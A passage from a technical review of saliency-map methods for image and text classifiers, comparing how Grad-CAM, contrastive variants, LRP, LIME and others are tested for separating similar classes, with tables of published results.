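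On CUB-200, Wang and Vasconcelos checked whether the highlighted parts were ones in which the two species differ. When the alternative species was a plausible mistake, 64% of the parts SCOUT highlighted with VGG-16 were correct, compared with 56% for an earlier method that searched through all pairs of regions. SCOUT processed 26.5 images a second, while the earlier method processed 0.02. This test measures whether the highlighted parts match how the birds differ, which may not be how the classifier tells them apart.

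They also used the maps to teach people to distinguish two warblers. Before training, every participant answered "Don't know" to every question. The participants then studied ten pairs of photographs with everything outside the highlighted regions darkened. Afterwards they identified 95% of new photographs correctly, compared with 60% for participants who saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for those who saw whole photographs. The 18-point advantage over whole photographs is good evidence that the highlighting helped people learn. It does not show that the three-part product was necessary, because no group studied ordinary Grad-CAM maps or a simple subtraction.

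### Vision transformers

Subtracting weights requires only a grid of features and a gradient for each class, so it also works outside convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, describes each patch by a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes information between patches using weights called attention. Zhang, Gu and colleagues ran all their experiments on two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so a phrase can take the place of a class. Grad-CAM responded weakly to the phrase "red epaulets" for a picture of a blackbird, but subtracting the score for "bird" located the red shoulder patches. Williamson and colleagues report no transformer results for CASE and limit their claims to convolutional networks.

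Some saliency maps for transformers cannot separate classes. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers without using any class's output, so its maps for two classes are identical and their difference is zero everywhere. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses rollout on CUB-200 only to see which parts of an image a model attends to, and adds a version weighted by the gradient of the target's logit to find the evidence for a class. The weighted version depends on the class, but it explains only one logit, so it would need to include a rival class to show what separates the two.

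The name "Grad-CAM" is also less informative for transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) documents that papers using the name differ in, for example, which output they differentiate, which layer they use, and whether the features are patch descriptions or attention maps. Their results may therefore not be comparable. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists a newer method, Prompt-CAM, which is designed for fine-grained analysis with vision transformers.

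### Choosing a method

For a question about two named classes, fully subtracting the rival's weights is the best starting point, because the resulting map explains the difference between the two logits. Leaving out the final ReLU and drawing negative values in a second colour also shows which parts of the photograph favour the rival. Subtraction adds negligible time. Piland and colleagues timed Grad-CAM at 52 milliseconds per map and their subtracted versions at about 50.

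If nobody has named a rival class, separate maps against the two or three most probable alternatives are easier to interpret than an average, provided the viewer has time to look at them. Finer-CAM's default is a reasonable compromise when there is room for only one map and it should still show the object's outline. CASE suits a review of the classes a model habitually confuses, where the rivals should stay the same across photographs, but its maps need the check for small remainders. Contrastive Excitation Backprop suits crowded scenes in which the classes are different objects. For teaching people to recognise a species, SCOUT's paired photographs have the most direct support. Ordinary Grad-CAM or Excitation Backprop is better for simply finding the bird. Adding the contrast to Excitation Backprop raised its error in drawing boxes around whole objects from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the map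 shrank to the most distinctive part.

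## Testing whether saliency maps separate classes

A test of class discrimination needs at least two classes. The simplest test is to draw maps for two classes on the same photograph and check whether they differ. Other tests check whether a map falls on the right object, how removing the highlighted region changes the scores for both classes, and what people can tell from the map. A map can score well on any of these tests without separating similar classes.

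### Swapping in the least likely class

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed the rank correlation between the saliency maps for a network's most probable and least probable classes. They did this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. For one photograph, the most probable class was Cardigan Welsh corgi and the least probable was black widow spider. A spider map should be uninformative on a picture without a spider, so the researchers wanted correlations close to zero.

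On a VGG-16 network, Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backprop had correlations close to 1 at every layer. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop had the correlation closest to zero. Grad-CAM had a negative correlation, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the network having learned that evidence for one class counts against the other.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, repeated the comparison on two other photo datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC, with a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 network. They used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Two of the methods they tested, occlusion and RISE, cover parts of the picture and record how the class's score changes.

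| Method | Average correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.46 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 |
| Occlusion | −0.10 |
| RISE | −0.24 |

A correlation of 0.99 between maps for different classes is enough to reject Guided Backpropagation as a way of separating classes. But as Li and colleagues note, a low correlation is necessary for a good method but not sufficient. Random noise drawn separately for each class would have a correlation of about zero without explaining the prediction.

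Changing the network can also lower the correlation. Rebuffi and colleagues propose giving the network one small training step towards the chosen class before drawing the map. This reduced the correlation for nearly all methods, but the two maps then come from slightly different networks.

As with a randomly chosen class, a method can pass this test while drawing the same map for a corgi and a terrier.

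The similarly named sensitivity score in *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) measures how much a map changes when the prediction changes, either because the picture was altered or because a less trained version of the network was used. The paper never compares maps for different classes on the same picture and network. Its combined score is also higher for maps that stay the same when the prediction does. Grad-CAM had the best average of seven methods, 64.7%, but with a ResNet-50 on the bird photographs of CUB-200 it scored 44.0%, compared with 60.1% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to capture small differences between species, but it scored best on the same birds with a vision transformer.

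### Comparing the two most probable classes

Williamson and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing the two most probable classes. They used four networks and two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each combination, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each of the two classes, they drew a map and selected the 5% of pixels with the highest values. They then counted the pixels the two selections shared. Two random selections would share 5% of their pixels on average.

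They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each image's difference from 50% overlap. The null hypothesis was that the median overlap is at least 50%. A method passes if the p-value is below 0.05, which rejects this hypothesis. The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet. The last column shows the same test on DenseNet with maps drawn from a later layer.

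| | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | DenseNet-201, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.0 | <0.0001 | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | <0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Layer-CAM | 1.0 | 1.0 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | 1.0 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

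Grad-CAM fails the test on three of the four networks, but this does not prove that its two maps are the same. On ConvNeXt, the p-value of 0.87 is compatible with a median overlap above or below 50%. The p-values of 1.0 on ResNet and VGG are more informative. Because the test is one-sided, they mean that a test in the opposite direction would have found overlap significantly above 50%. But with hundreds of images, a median overlap of 55% could produce this result, and two maps that share 55% of their brightest pixels still differ considerably.

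A pass also indicates little about the size of the difference. Median overlaps of 45% and 5% could both give p-values below 0.0001, so a table of medians would have been more useful than one of p-values.

The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. Williamson and colleagues call it lenient, and it is ten times the overlap expected by chance. Small shifts in a map can greatly change the overlap. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's map is usually a 7 by 7 grid of numbers before the software enlarges it, so the top 5% covers about two and a half cells. Moving the peak by one cell could remove much of the overlap without making the map more informative.

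Sometimes a large overlap is correct, because a classifier may recognise two breeds of dog by the same region. In the three-bird example, the exact maps for grosbeak and goldfinch both have their highest value on the wing, so their brightest quarters overlap completely. The wing's value is still higher for the grosbeak (1.90) than for the goldfinch (0.90), but a test that compares only the locations of the brightest pixels misses this difference.

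Contrastive methods, by contrast, pass almost automatically. Full subtraction gives mirror-image maps, which cannot share any positive region. CASE has a similar effect. Suppose the two classes are each other's only rival, and their gradients g₁ and g₂ have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c. CASE replaces them with g₁ − c g₂ and g₂ − c g₁. The dot product of these remainders is

c − c − c + c³ = −c(1 − c²)

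Each remainder has length √(1 − c²), so their cosine similarity is −c. For the grosbeak and the grandala, CASE changes a similarity of 0.79 into −0.79. The more alike two classes are, the less alike CASE makes their maps. The relation is only approximate because CASE averages three rivals chosen from the network's errors. The results therefore confirm that the subtraction works as intended, but they don't show that the pixels CASE selects matter to the classifier.

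### Why the DenseNet result depends on the layer

Every method passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used the final convolutional layer. When they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. They attribute the difference to the number of active feature maps. The convolutional layer averaged fewer than 20 per class, compared with roughly a thousand in the normalisation layer, and they argue that the smaller set is more specific to each class.

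DenseNet's design suggests a less favourable explanation. In DenseNet-201, the final convolution produces only 32 feature maps, which the network combines with nearly 1,900 from earlier layers before it classifies the picture. A Grad-CAM map from that convolution therefore leaves out most of what the classifier uses. The normalisation layer contains all of it, so Grad-CAM's failure there is better evidence about how it explains the whole prediction. Williamson and colleagues retrained the network on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points, and every method passed each time with the convolutional layer. This rules out a lucky training run, but not the possibility that the maps cover only a small part of the evidence.

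### Putting known objects in known places

A grid test joins several photographs, each of a different class, into one picture, so the tester knows where the evidence for each class should be. A saliency map for one class should highlight that class's photograph. *Greedy PIG* (2023), which uses the test to compare two attribution methods, credits it to Böhle and colleagues.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built grids of two by two ImageNet photographs. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is

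score = positive attribution inside the class's photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1. This score uses the whole map and needs no hand-drawn boxes, unlike the pointing game, which checks only the map's highest point.

Rao and colleagues generated 2,000 maps per method on VGG-19 and ResNet-152 networks. They applied every method at several depths so that Grad-CAM had no advantage from being applied at a late layer. They published the scores as plots, so the table describes the pattern instead of giving numbers.

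| Method | Maps drawn at the pixels | Maps drawn at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Noisy, with positive values almost as likely outside the right photograph as inside | About as good as Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good |
| LRP with a positive-only rule in the convolutional layers | Good | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage over pixel gradients therefore comes from the layer at which it stops. Rebuffi and colleagues found the same dependence with the pointing game, where Grad-CAM at most earlier layers of a ResNet-50 did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture. Grad-CAM applies the same feature-map weights at every position, so it cannot separate dogs from cats if the maps respond to both, as they often do in earlier layers.

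LRP's good scores are compatible with the finding that positive-only rules lose information about the class, because Rao and colleagues kept a signed rule in the dense layers. With that rule, the choice of class can brighten or darken whole regions of the map, and a grid test only requires brightening the right quarter. The result also depends heavily on the exact rule, as the scores changed greatly when they varied how much extra weight LRP gave to positive contributions.

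Blurred maps can also score well with little detail. When Rao and colleagues smoothed Integrated Gradients maps with a filter 257 pixels wide, the method overtook Grad-CAM on VGG-19. The filter was wider than each photograph in the grid (224 pixels), so a map can get a high score even if it is too coarse to distinguish a wing from a head.

The grid can also penalise accurate maps when its classes share features. *Greedy PIG* shows a grid of three dogs (a schipperke, an otterhound and a Cardigan corgi) and a sea snake. In a grid with two kinds of dog, Rao and colleagues found that covering either dog affected the score for the first dog's class.

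The bird classifier shows how large this effect can be. When a photograph of a grosbeak is placed beside one of a grandala and the branches are ignored, the grosbeak's body and wing bars contribute 4.0 to the grosbeak's logit, and the grandala's blue body contributes another 3.0. An exact map of the grosbeak's logit therefore scores 4.0 / 7.0, or 57%, compared with 50% for an even spread over the two photographs. An exact map of the logit difference between the two birds scores 2.2 / 2.4, or 92%. The first map's low score comes from the choice of output, so it isn't evidence against the attribution method.

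To make such cases unambiguous, Rao and colleagues also processed each photograph separately and gave each its own classifier, so that the other photographs could not influence its score. They placed photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. When explaining the top-left classifier's score, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs, although the bottom-right one could not have affected that score. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient made almost no such errors, since the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. This is strong evidence that Grad-CAM can highlight regions the model did not use. But disconnecting the photographs removes all competition between them, so the experiment tests faithfulness rather than whether a method can separate rival classes.

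### Hiding the highlighted region

Masking tests hide the brightest part of a map and record the fall in the predicted class's probability. Williamson and colleagues did this with the top 5% of pixels. The average falls were:

| | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
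| Layer-CAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network. It beat Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM on ConvNeXt, and it lost to Layer-CAM and Score-CAM on VGG. (The discussion in the paper lists Grad-CAM++ as a third method that beat CASE on VGG, but the tabulated figure for Grad-CAM++ is the lowest on that network.)

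Williamson and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between finding the pixels that separate two classes and finding those whose removal lowers confidence most. These pixels can differ because hiding evidence that several classes share can also lower confidence sharply. Removing features one at a time shows this conflict in the three-bird classifier.

| Feature removed | Grosbeak | Grandala | Goldfinch | Fall in grosbeak's probability | Relative drop against grandala | Fall in the logit difference |
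|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | | | |
| Blue body | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Wing bars | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

Removing the blue body lowers the grosbeak's probability more than removing the wing bars does. An ordinary masking test would therefore score a map of the body above a map of the wing bars, although the wing bars are what separate the grosbeak from the grandala.

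The relative confidence drop, the main score in the Finer-CAM experiments, corrects the order by subtracting the fall in the rival's probability from the fall in the target's. Removing the wing bars raises the grandala's probability by 0.35, which counts as a negative fall and increases the relative drop to 0.69. Removing the blue body gives a relative drop of 0.42.

That is still a high score for a feature that hardly distinguishes the two birds. The body scores this high because removing it moves probability from the grosbeak to the goldfinch, a class outside the comparison. The relative drop has another weakness when the classifier is very confident. A rival with a probability of 0.001 can fall by at most 0.001, so the score is almost the same as the ordinary drop unless hiding the region makes the rival more likely.

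The fall in the logit difference has neither problem. It is 0.2 for the body and 2.0 for the wing bars, which equal the features' contributions to the grosbeak's lead over the grandala. Testers can compute it from the probabilities alone, as the fall in log(pₜ / pᵣ), where pₜ and pᵣ are the probabilities of the target and the rival. They should also report the probabilities themselves, because a large change in the odds between two classes matters little if hiding the region has made both improbable.

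### Scores for contrastive maps

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most masking tests address only "Why a husky?" and neglect "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" It proposes four scores. Two are for groups of classes, such as cars against trucks, and two compare a single predicted class with either one rival or the rest of its group.

For a single rival, class A is the predicted class and class B is the next most probable class from the same group. The tester starts with a map of what favours B over A, then blacks out its brightest 10% of pixels, 20%, and so on up to 90%. The score is the area under the curve of

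p_A − p_B

as the blacked-out share grows. If the map is right, the evidence for B disappears first and A stays ahead. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that combines gradients from several layers, scored 25.1. Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5.

A map can do well on this metric without finding any evidence for B. Class A is ahead from the start, so blacking out irrelevant background keeps it ahead. In the bird example, removing the branch leaves the gap between grosbeak and grandala at its original 0.78. A comparison with maps that highlight only background would show how much of a score comes from this initial lead, but the published tables don't include one. They also include only methods that Elisha and colleagues had adapted to the question, so they rank the adapted methods but don't show how much the contrast improved each one.

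The score for a class against its group averages the fall in the predicted class's probability and the mean rise in the other members' probabilities. The best methods scored only about 5 on this measure. Elisha and colleagues infer that separating a class from its whole group may be harder than separating it from one rival. But the two scores can't be compared this way, because the score against one rival measures the gap that remains, while the group score averages two changes.

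Part of their argument against earlier contrastive scores is circular as well. They object that a score from Xie and colleagues ranks Iterated Integrated Attributions third, although that method's maps look focused and it ranks first on the new scores. This counts against the earlier score only if one already trusts the new ones. Their objection to multiplying the two classes' probabilities is stronger, because a low starting probability for the rival class distorts the result whatever the map highlights.

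In all masking tests, the masks themselves can affect the prediction, because a photograph with black holes is unlike anything in the training data and the shape of a hole can itself influence the model. Li and colleagues started with a blurred picture of an aeroplane and restored the highlighted pixels in order. A few more pixels raised the probability of "aeroplane" from nearly zero to nearly one. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur and noise in place of black pixels and found similar trends, so the ranking of methods may be more reliable than the result for any single picture.

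### Asking people to choose between maps

Automatic tests cannot establish whether a person learns anything from a map. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend testing this separately from faithfulness.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies for *HIVE* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 50 participants. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on CUB-200 birds, they accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of incorrect ones. The maps did little to help participants spot errors, and participants tended to believe the model.

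The distinction task is closer to a test of class discrimination. Participants saw a photograph with four maps, one for each of four candidate classes, and had to choose the map for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In a second question, they had to choose the map for the class the model had predicted. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

| | Birds, model correct | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model correct | ImageNet, model wrong |
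|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct class's map | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Chose the predicted class's map | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The 71.2% for birds is weak evidence that Grad-CAM separates similar species, because Kim and colleagues had removed the class names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. Participants did not know which map was for the grosbeak, so they could not check whether it showed the right evidence for that species. They could only pick the map that looked most convincing, for example the one that covered the bird most neatly.

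The results for wrong predictions support this reading. Participants found the map for the species the model chose 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, but they found the map for the true species no more often than chance. The appearance of a Grad-CAM map therefore seems to reveal something about which class the model favoured.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet task, this time showing participants the name of the correct class beside the photograph. Accuracy with Grad-CAM on correct predictions went from 51.2% to 49.2%, a difference well within chance variation. If the maps had contained recognisable evidence for each class, knowing what to look for should have helped. Participants' choices were not meaningfully related to how well the maps located the object, as measured by the pointing game and two similar scores.

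*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which gives unreliable answers. That criticism concerns explanations that compare a picture with stored examples, and it applies less to a task where people choose between four heatmaps.

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) gave people a similar choice with 20 kinds of animal. Participants, who knew some machine learning, saw a photograph and the maps for the model's four most probable classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. They chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 35.8% with contrastive Excitation Backprop and 31.7% with gradient maps. With FullGrad (23.7%) and Integrated Gradients (22.2%), they did no better than guessing.

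Samuel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM may have done well because it highlights large regions. A participant who can see a tiger in the photograph may choose the map that covers the animal best. This strategy succeeds whenever that map belongs to the true class, even if no map highlights what distinguishes a tiger from a bobcat.

Another of their experiments shows that ratings are a poor substitute for such a choice. They asked participants whether a method's maps highlighted the same parts of a bird in five photographs of one species. FullGrad received the highest rating, 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM the lowest, 3.22. But a method that outlined every bird the same way, whatever the target class, would also look very consistent.

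### Why Grad-CAM succeeds with two objects and fails with two similar classes

Grad-CAM separates classes well when they are different objects, as in the grid test and the original study with people, but Williamson and colleagues find that it often fails to separate a network's two most probable classes. The results differ because of where the active feature maps lie.

If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, different feature maps are active on each animal, so switching the explained class from dog to cat moves the highlight. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and the network's two most probable classes are usually alternative labels for it. The active feature maps then lie mostly on that object, and switching between classes with similar weights doesn't move the highlight.

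Choosing the least likely class in the correlation test has the same effect as adding a second object. The model's weights for "corgi" and "black widow spider" are very different, so the two maps differ even though the photograph contains only the dog.

Someone who needs to separate two similar classes should test on pairs that the classifier confuses. A useful comparison hides three regions of equal size, one at a time: one highlighted by the contrastive map, one highlighted by the ordinary Grad-CAM map, and one chosen at random on the same object. If the contrastive map has found the evidence that separates the classes, hiding its region should reduce the target's log-odds against the rival the most. The random region should be on the object because a background region would be too weak a baseline.

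## Testing whether highlighted words identify the class

In several image tests, participants saw the whole photograph and could pick the map that covered the object best. Text allows a stricter test, because a few words keep much of their meaning when the reader cannot see the rest of the document. The tester can hide everything except the highlighted words and ask a reader which class those words suggest.

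Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, ran this test on nine explanation methods. For predictions that a classifier made with a probability above 0.9, they showed readers only the three words or phrases that a method ranked highest as evidence. Readers chose the most likely class of the hidden document and stated whether they were confident. A confident answer scored 1 if it matched the classifier's prediction and −1 if it did not. An unsure answer scored 0.5 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. Because answers were scored against the predicted class rather than the true one, a method could do well on a misclassified text only if it led readers to the same wrong class.

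One dataset contained Amazon product reviews labelled positive or negative. The other contained abstracts from the preprint server arXiv in computer science, mathematics and physics, excluding any that belonged to more than one of these subjects. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni picked 100 texts from each dataset, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question about a review. The abstracts require some background, so graduates and postgraduate students in the three subjects and in engineering answered the questions about them, one person per question. Including two other tasks in the same study, 367 people worked on the reviews and 121 on the abstracts.

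The classifiers were one-dimensional convolutional networks, which slide filters along a text. Each network has 150 filters, 50 each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter passes on only its highest value in the text, so in effect it picks out one phrase. Two more layers turn the 150 values into logits. The networks reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 on the reviews and 0.94 on the abstracts.

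### How the methods choose words and phrases

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by the gradient of the target's logit, to this kind of network. Write vₖ for the value that filter k passes on and zₜ for the logit of the target class. Their method, Grad-CAM-Text, gives filter k the effect

Eₖₜ = max(∂zₜ/∂vₖ, 0) × vₖ

The method then scores each word by adding up the effects of all the filters whose phrase contains it, and scores each phrase by adding up its words' scores. It shows the highest-scoring phrases that do not overlap. For counter-evidence, it uses the minimum instead of the maximum.

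As an invented case, take the review "sturdy case but hard to open" and three filters that respond to it.

| Phrase the filter picks | Value | Gradient of the "positive" logit | Effect for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sturdy case | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| hard to open | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| hard to open | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

"Sturdy" and "case" receive 1.2 each, so their phrase scores 2.4. The words in "hard to open" receive 0.3 each, so that phrase scores 0.9 and appears second in the list of evidence for "positive". But its two filters contribute −1.2 and 0.3 to the positive logit, a total of −0.9, and the phrase would also come first in the list of counter-evidence.

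This happens because Grad-CAM-Text discards negative gradients filter by filter before summing, whereas ordinary Grad-CAM sums the feature maps before applying its ReLU. It also happens on real text. For one published review of a kitchen tool, "Hope this helps someone" is among the top five phrases both for and against the predicted class.

LIME, the best-known of the other methods, deletes a random set of words from the text 5,000 times, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's weight in that model is its attribution. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested LRP and DeepLIFT (with an all-zero reference input), each with single words and with phrases of two to four words.

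Their other new method trains a decision tree for each class to imitate the layers that turn filter values into a prediction. At each step, the tree checks whether one filter's value exceeds a threshold. The method shows the phrases whose filters exceeded the threshold, but only for filters whose high values are associated more with the predicted class than with any other. They used random words and random phrases as baselines.

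### Recognising the class of a wrong prediction

The table gives the average scores for the guessing task.

| | Reviews, all | Reviews, classifier right | Reviews, classifier wrong | Abstracts, all | Abstracts, classifier right | Abstracts, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
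| Decision trees | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.23 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

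On the reviews, Grad-CAM-Text and the trees did not differ significantly from LIME. On the abstracts, LIME did significantly better, and the difference came mostly from the misclassified abstracts.

The test is harder on misclassified texts, because a typical excerpt suggests the true class and the explanation method has to find the unusual words that favoured the prediction. In a correctly classified text, almost any typical excerpt suggests the predicted class, since the whole document is about that class. On misclassified reviews, LIME scored 0.64, while word-level LRP scored −0.01, about the same as guessing.

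One reviewer complained that a hip-hop compilation lacked the songs in its listing. The review was labelled positive, but the classifier predicted "negative". LIME's top three words were "not", "bought" and "3", and Grad-CAM-Text's first two phrases were "n't even on the" and "not what I was". Word-level LRP highlighted "it", "bought" and a full stop, which don't indicate the class the classifier predicted.

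The random baselines show that scores depend on the type of text. Random phrases from the abstracts scored 0.29, more than word-level LRP, whereas confident guessing between three subjects would average −0.33. Technical vocabulary appears throughout an abstract, so most excerpts reveal the subject. LIME's 0.70 on the abstracts is therefore less impressive than its 0.69 on the reviews, where random phrases scored only 0.12.

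Readers of the same review also often disagreed on the class. Their agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When readers also see the counter-evidence

The ranking changed when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Readers saw the predicted class, the probabilities of all the classes, and three fragments each of evidence and counter-evidence. They then had to name the document's true class without reading it. The task tested whether the explanations could help a person correct an uncertain classifier.

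No method helped much. On the reviews, the decision trees scored highest, at 0.10, and random words scored 0.05. On the abstracts, phrase-level LRP scored highest, at 0.17, while LIME scored −0.02 and the trees scored −0.11.

LRP's poor class discrimination did not hurt its results here, because readers could recognise an informative phrase whichever list it was in. The classifier gave one abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science, its true subject. As evidence for physics, LRP listed "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". A reader recognised the machine-learning vocabulary and confidently chose computer science. The phrases helped the reader identify the subject of the hidden text, but not understand why the network preferred physics. LIME found convincing words for both sides, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni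 think left readers undecided.

In a third task, readers saw evidence for the same prediction from two classifiers, one of them deliberately poor, and had to pick the more reasonable classifier. On the reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, but its score of 0.07 was not significantly better than that of random words. On abstracts that both classifiers had labelled correctly, phrase-level LRP scored 0.24 and phrase-level DeepLIFT 0.22, compared with 0.02 for LIME and −0.04 for Grad-CAM-Text. Fragments that make the class easy to guess can hide a classifier's faults, because a poor classifier's evidence then looks as sensible as a good one's.

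### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, devised a test that needs no human readers. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents and ran the classifier on each one. An explanation method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest for the predicted class came from a document of that class. The test applies the pointing game to a text equivalent of the image grid.

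They used restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, with two classes, and posts from 20 newsgroups, with one class per group. If the predicted class did not match the class of any passage in a hybrid document, no word could score a hit, so they discarded the document. This removed less than 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids but 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids.

The table shows the share of hits for two of the five networks. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text, runs the classifier on 3,000 excerpts of up to six words instead of deleting scattered words as LIME does.

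| | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Length of the logit's gradient | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input, logit | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input, probability | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Deleting one word | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
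| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| LIMSSE, logit | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| LIMSSE, probability | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A random word scores about two thirds on Yelp, probably because the classifier tends to choose the class that supplied most of the sentences. The newsgroup results therefore separate the methods more clearly. On the LSTM, the length of the gradient scored barely higher than a random word. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the length having no sign, so it cannot show whether a word counts for or against the class.

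However, the same measure scored 0.79 on the convolutional network. A method that cannot distinguish evidence from counter-evidence can therefore do well if the most influential word in the document usually supports the prediction. The test allows this because it uses explanations of only the predicted class. If testers also requested the top word for another class in the same hybrid document, a method that always chose the same word would be wrong for one of the two classes.

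Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's origin is imperfect ground truth. A positive review may contain a complaint and almost certainly contains neutral sentences. They therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute scores.

Hybrid documents also suit only tasks where a short phrase determines the class. In a second experiment, networks predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", where the answer depends on "link", not the nearer "editor". When the prediction was right, LRP gave the subject the most relevance in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. LIMSSE did so in only 62% to 67%, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb. Its six-word excerpts are often too short to contain both the subject and the verb's position.

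### Why LRP does well in one test and badly in the other

LRP was among the best methods on hybrid documents but among the worst when people guessed the class from the highlighted words. Both studies used plain LRP, which stayed specific to the class in the image experiments, so a loss of class information is unlikely to explain its low scores with readers.

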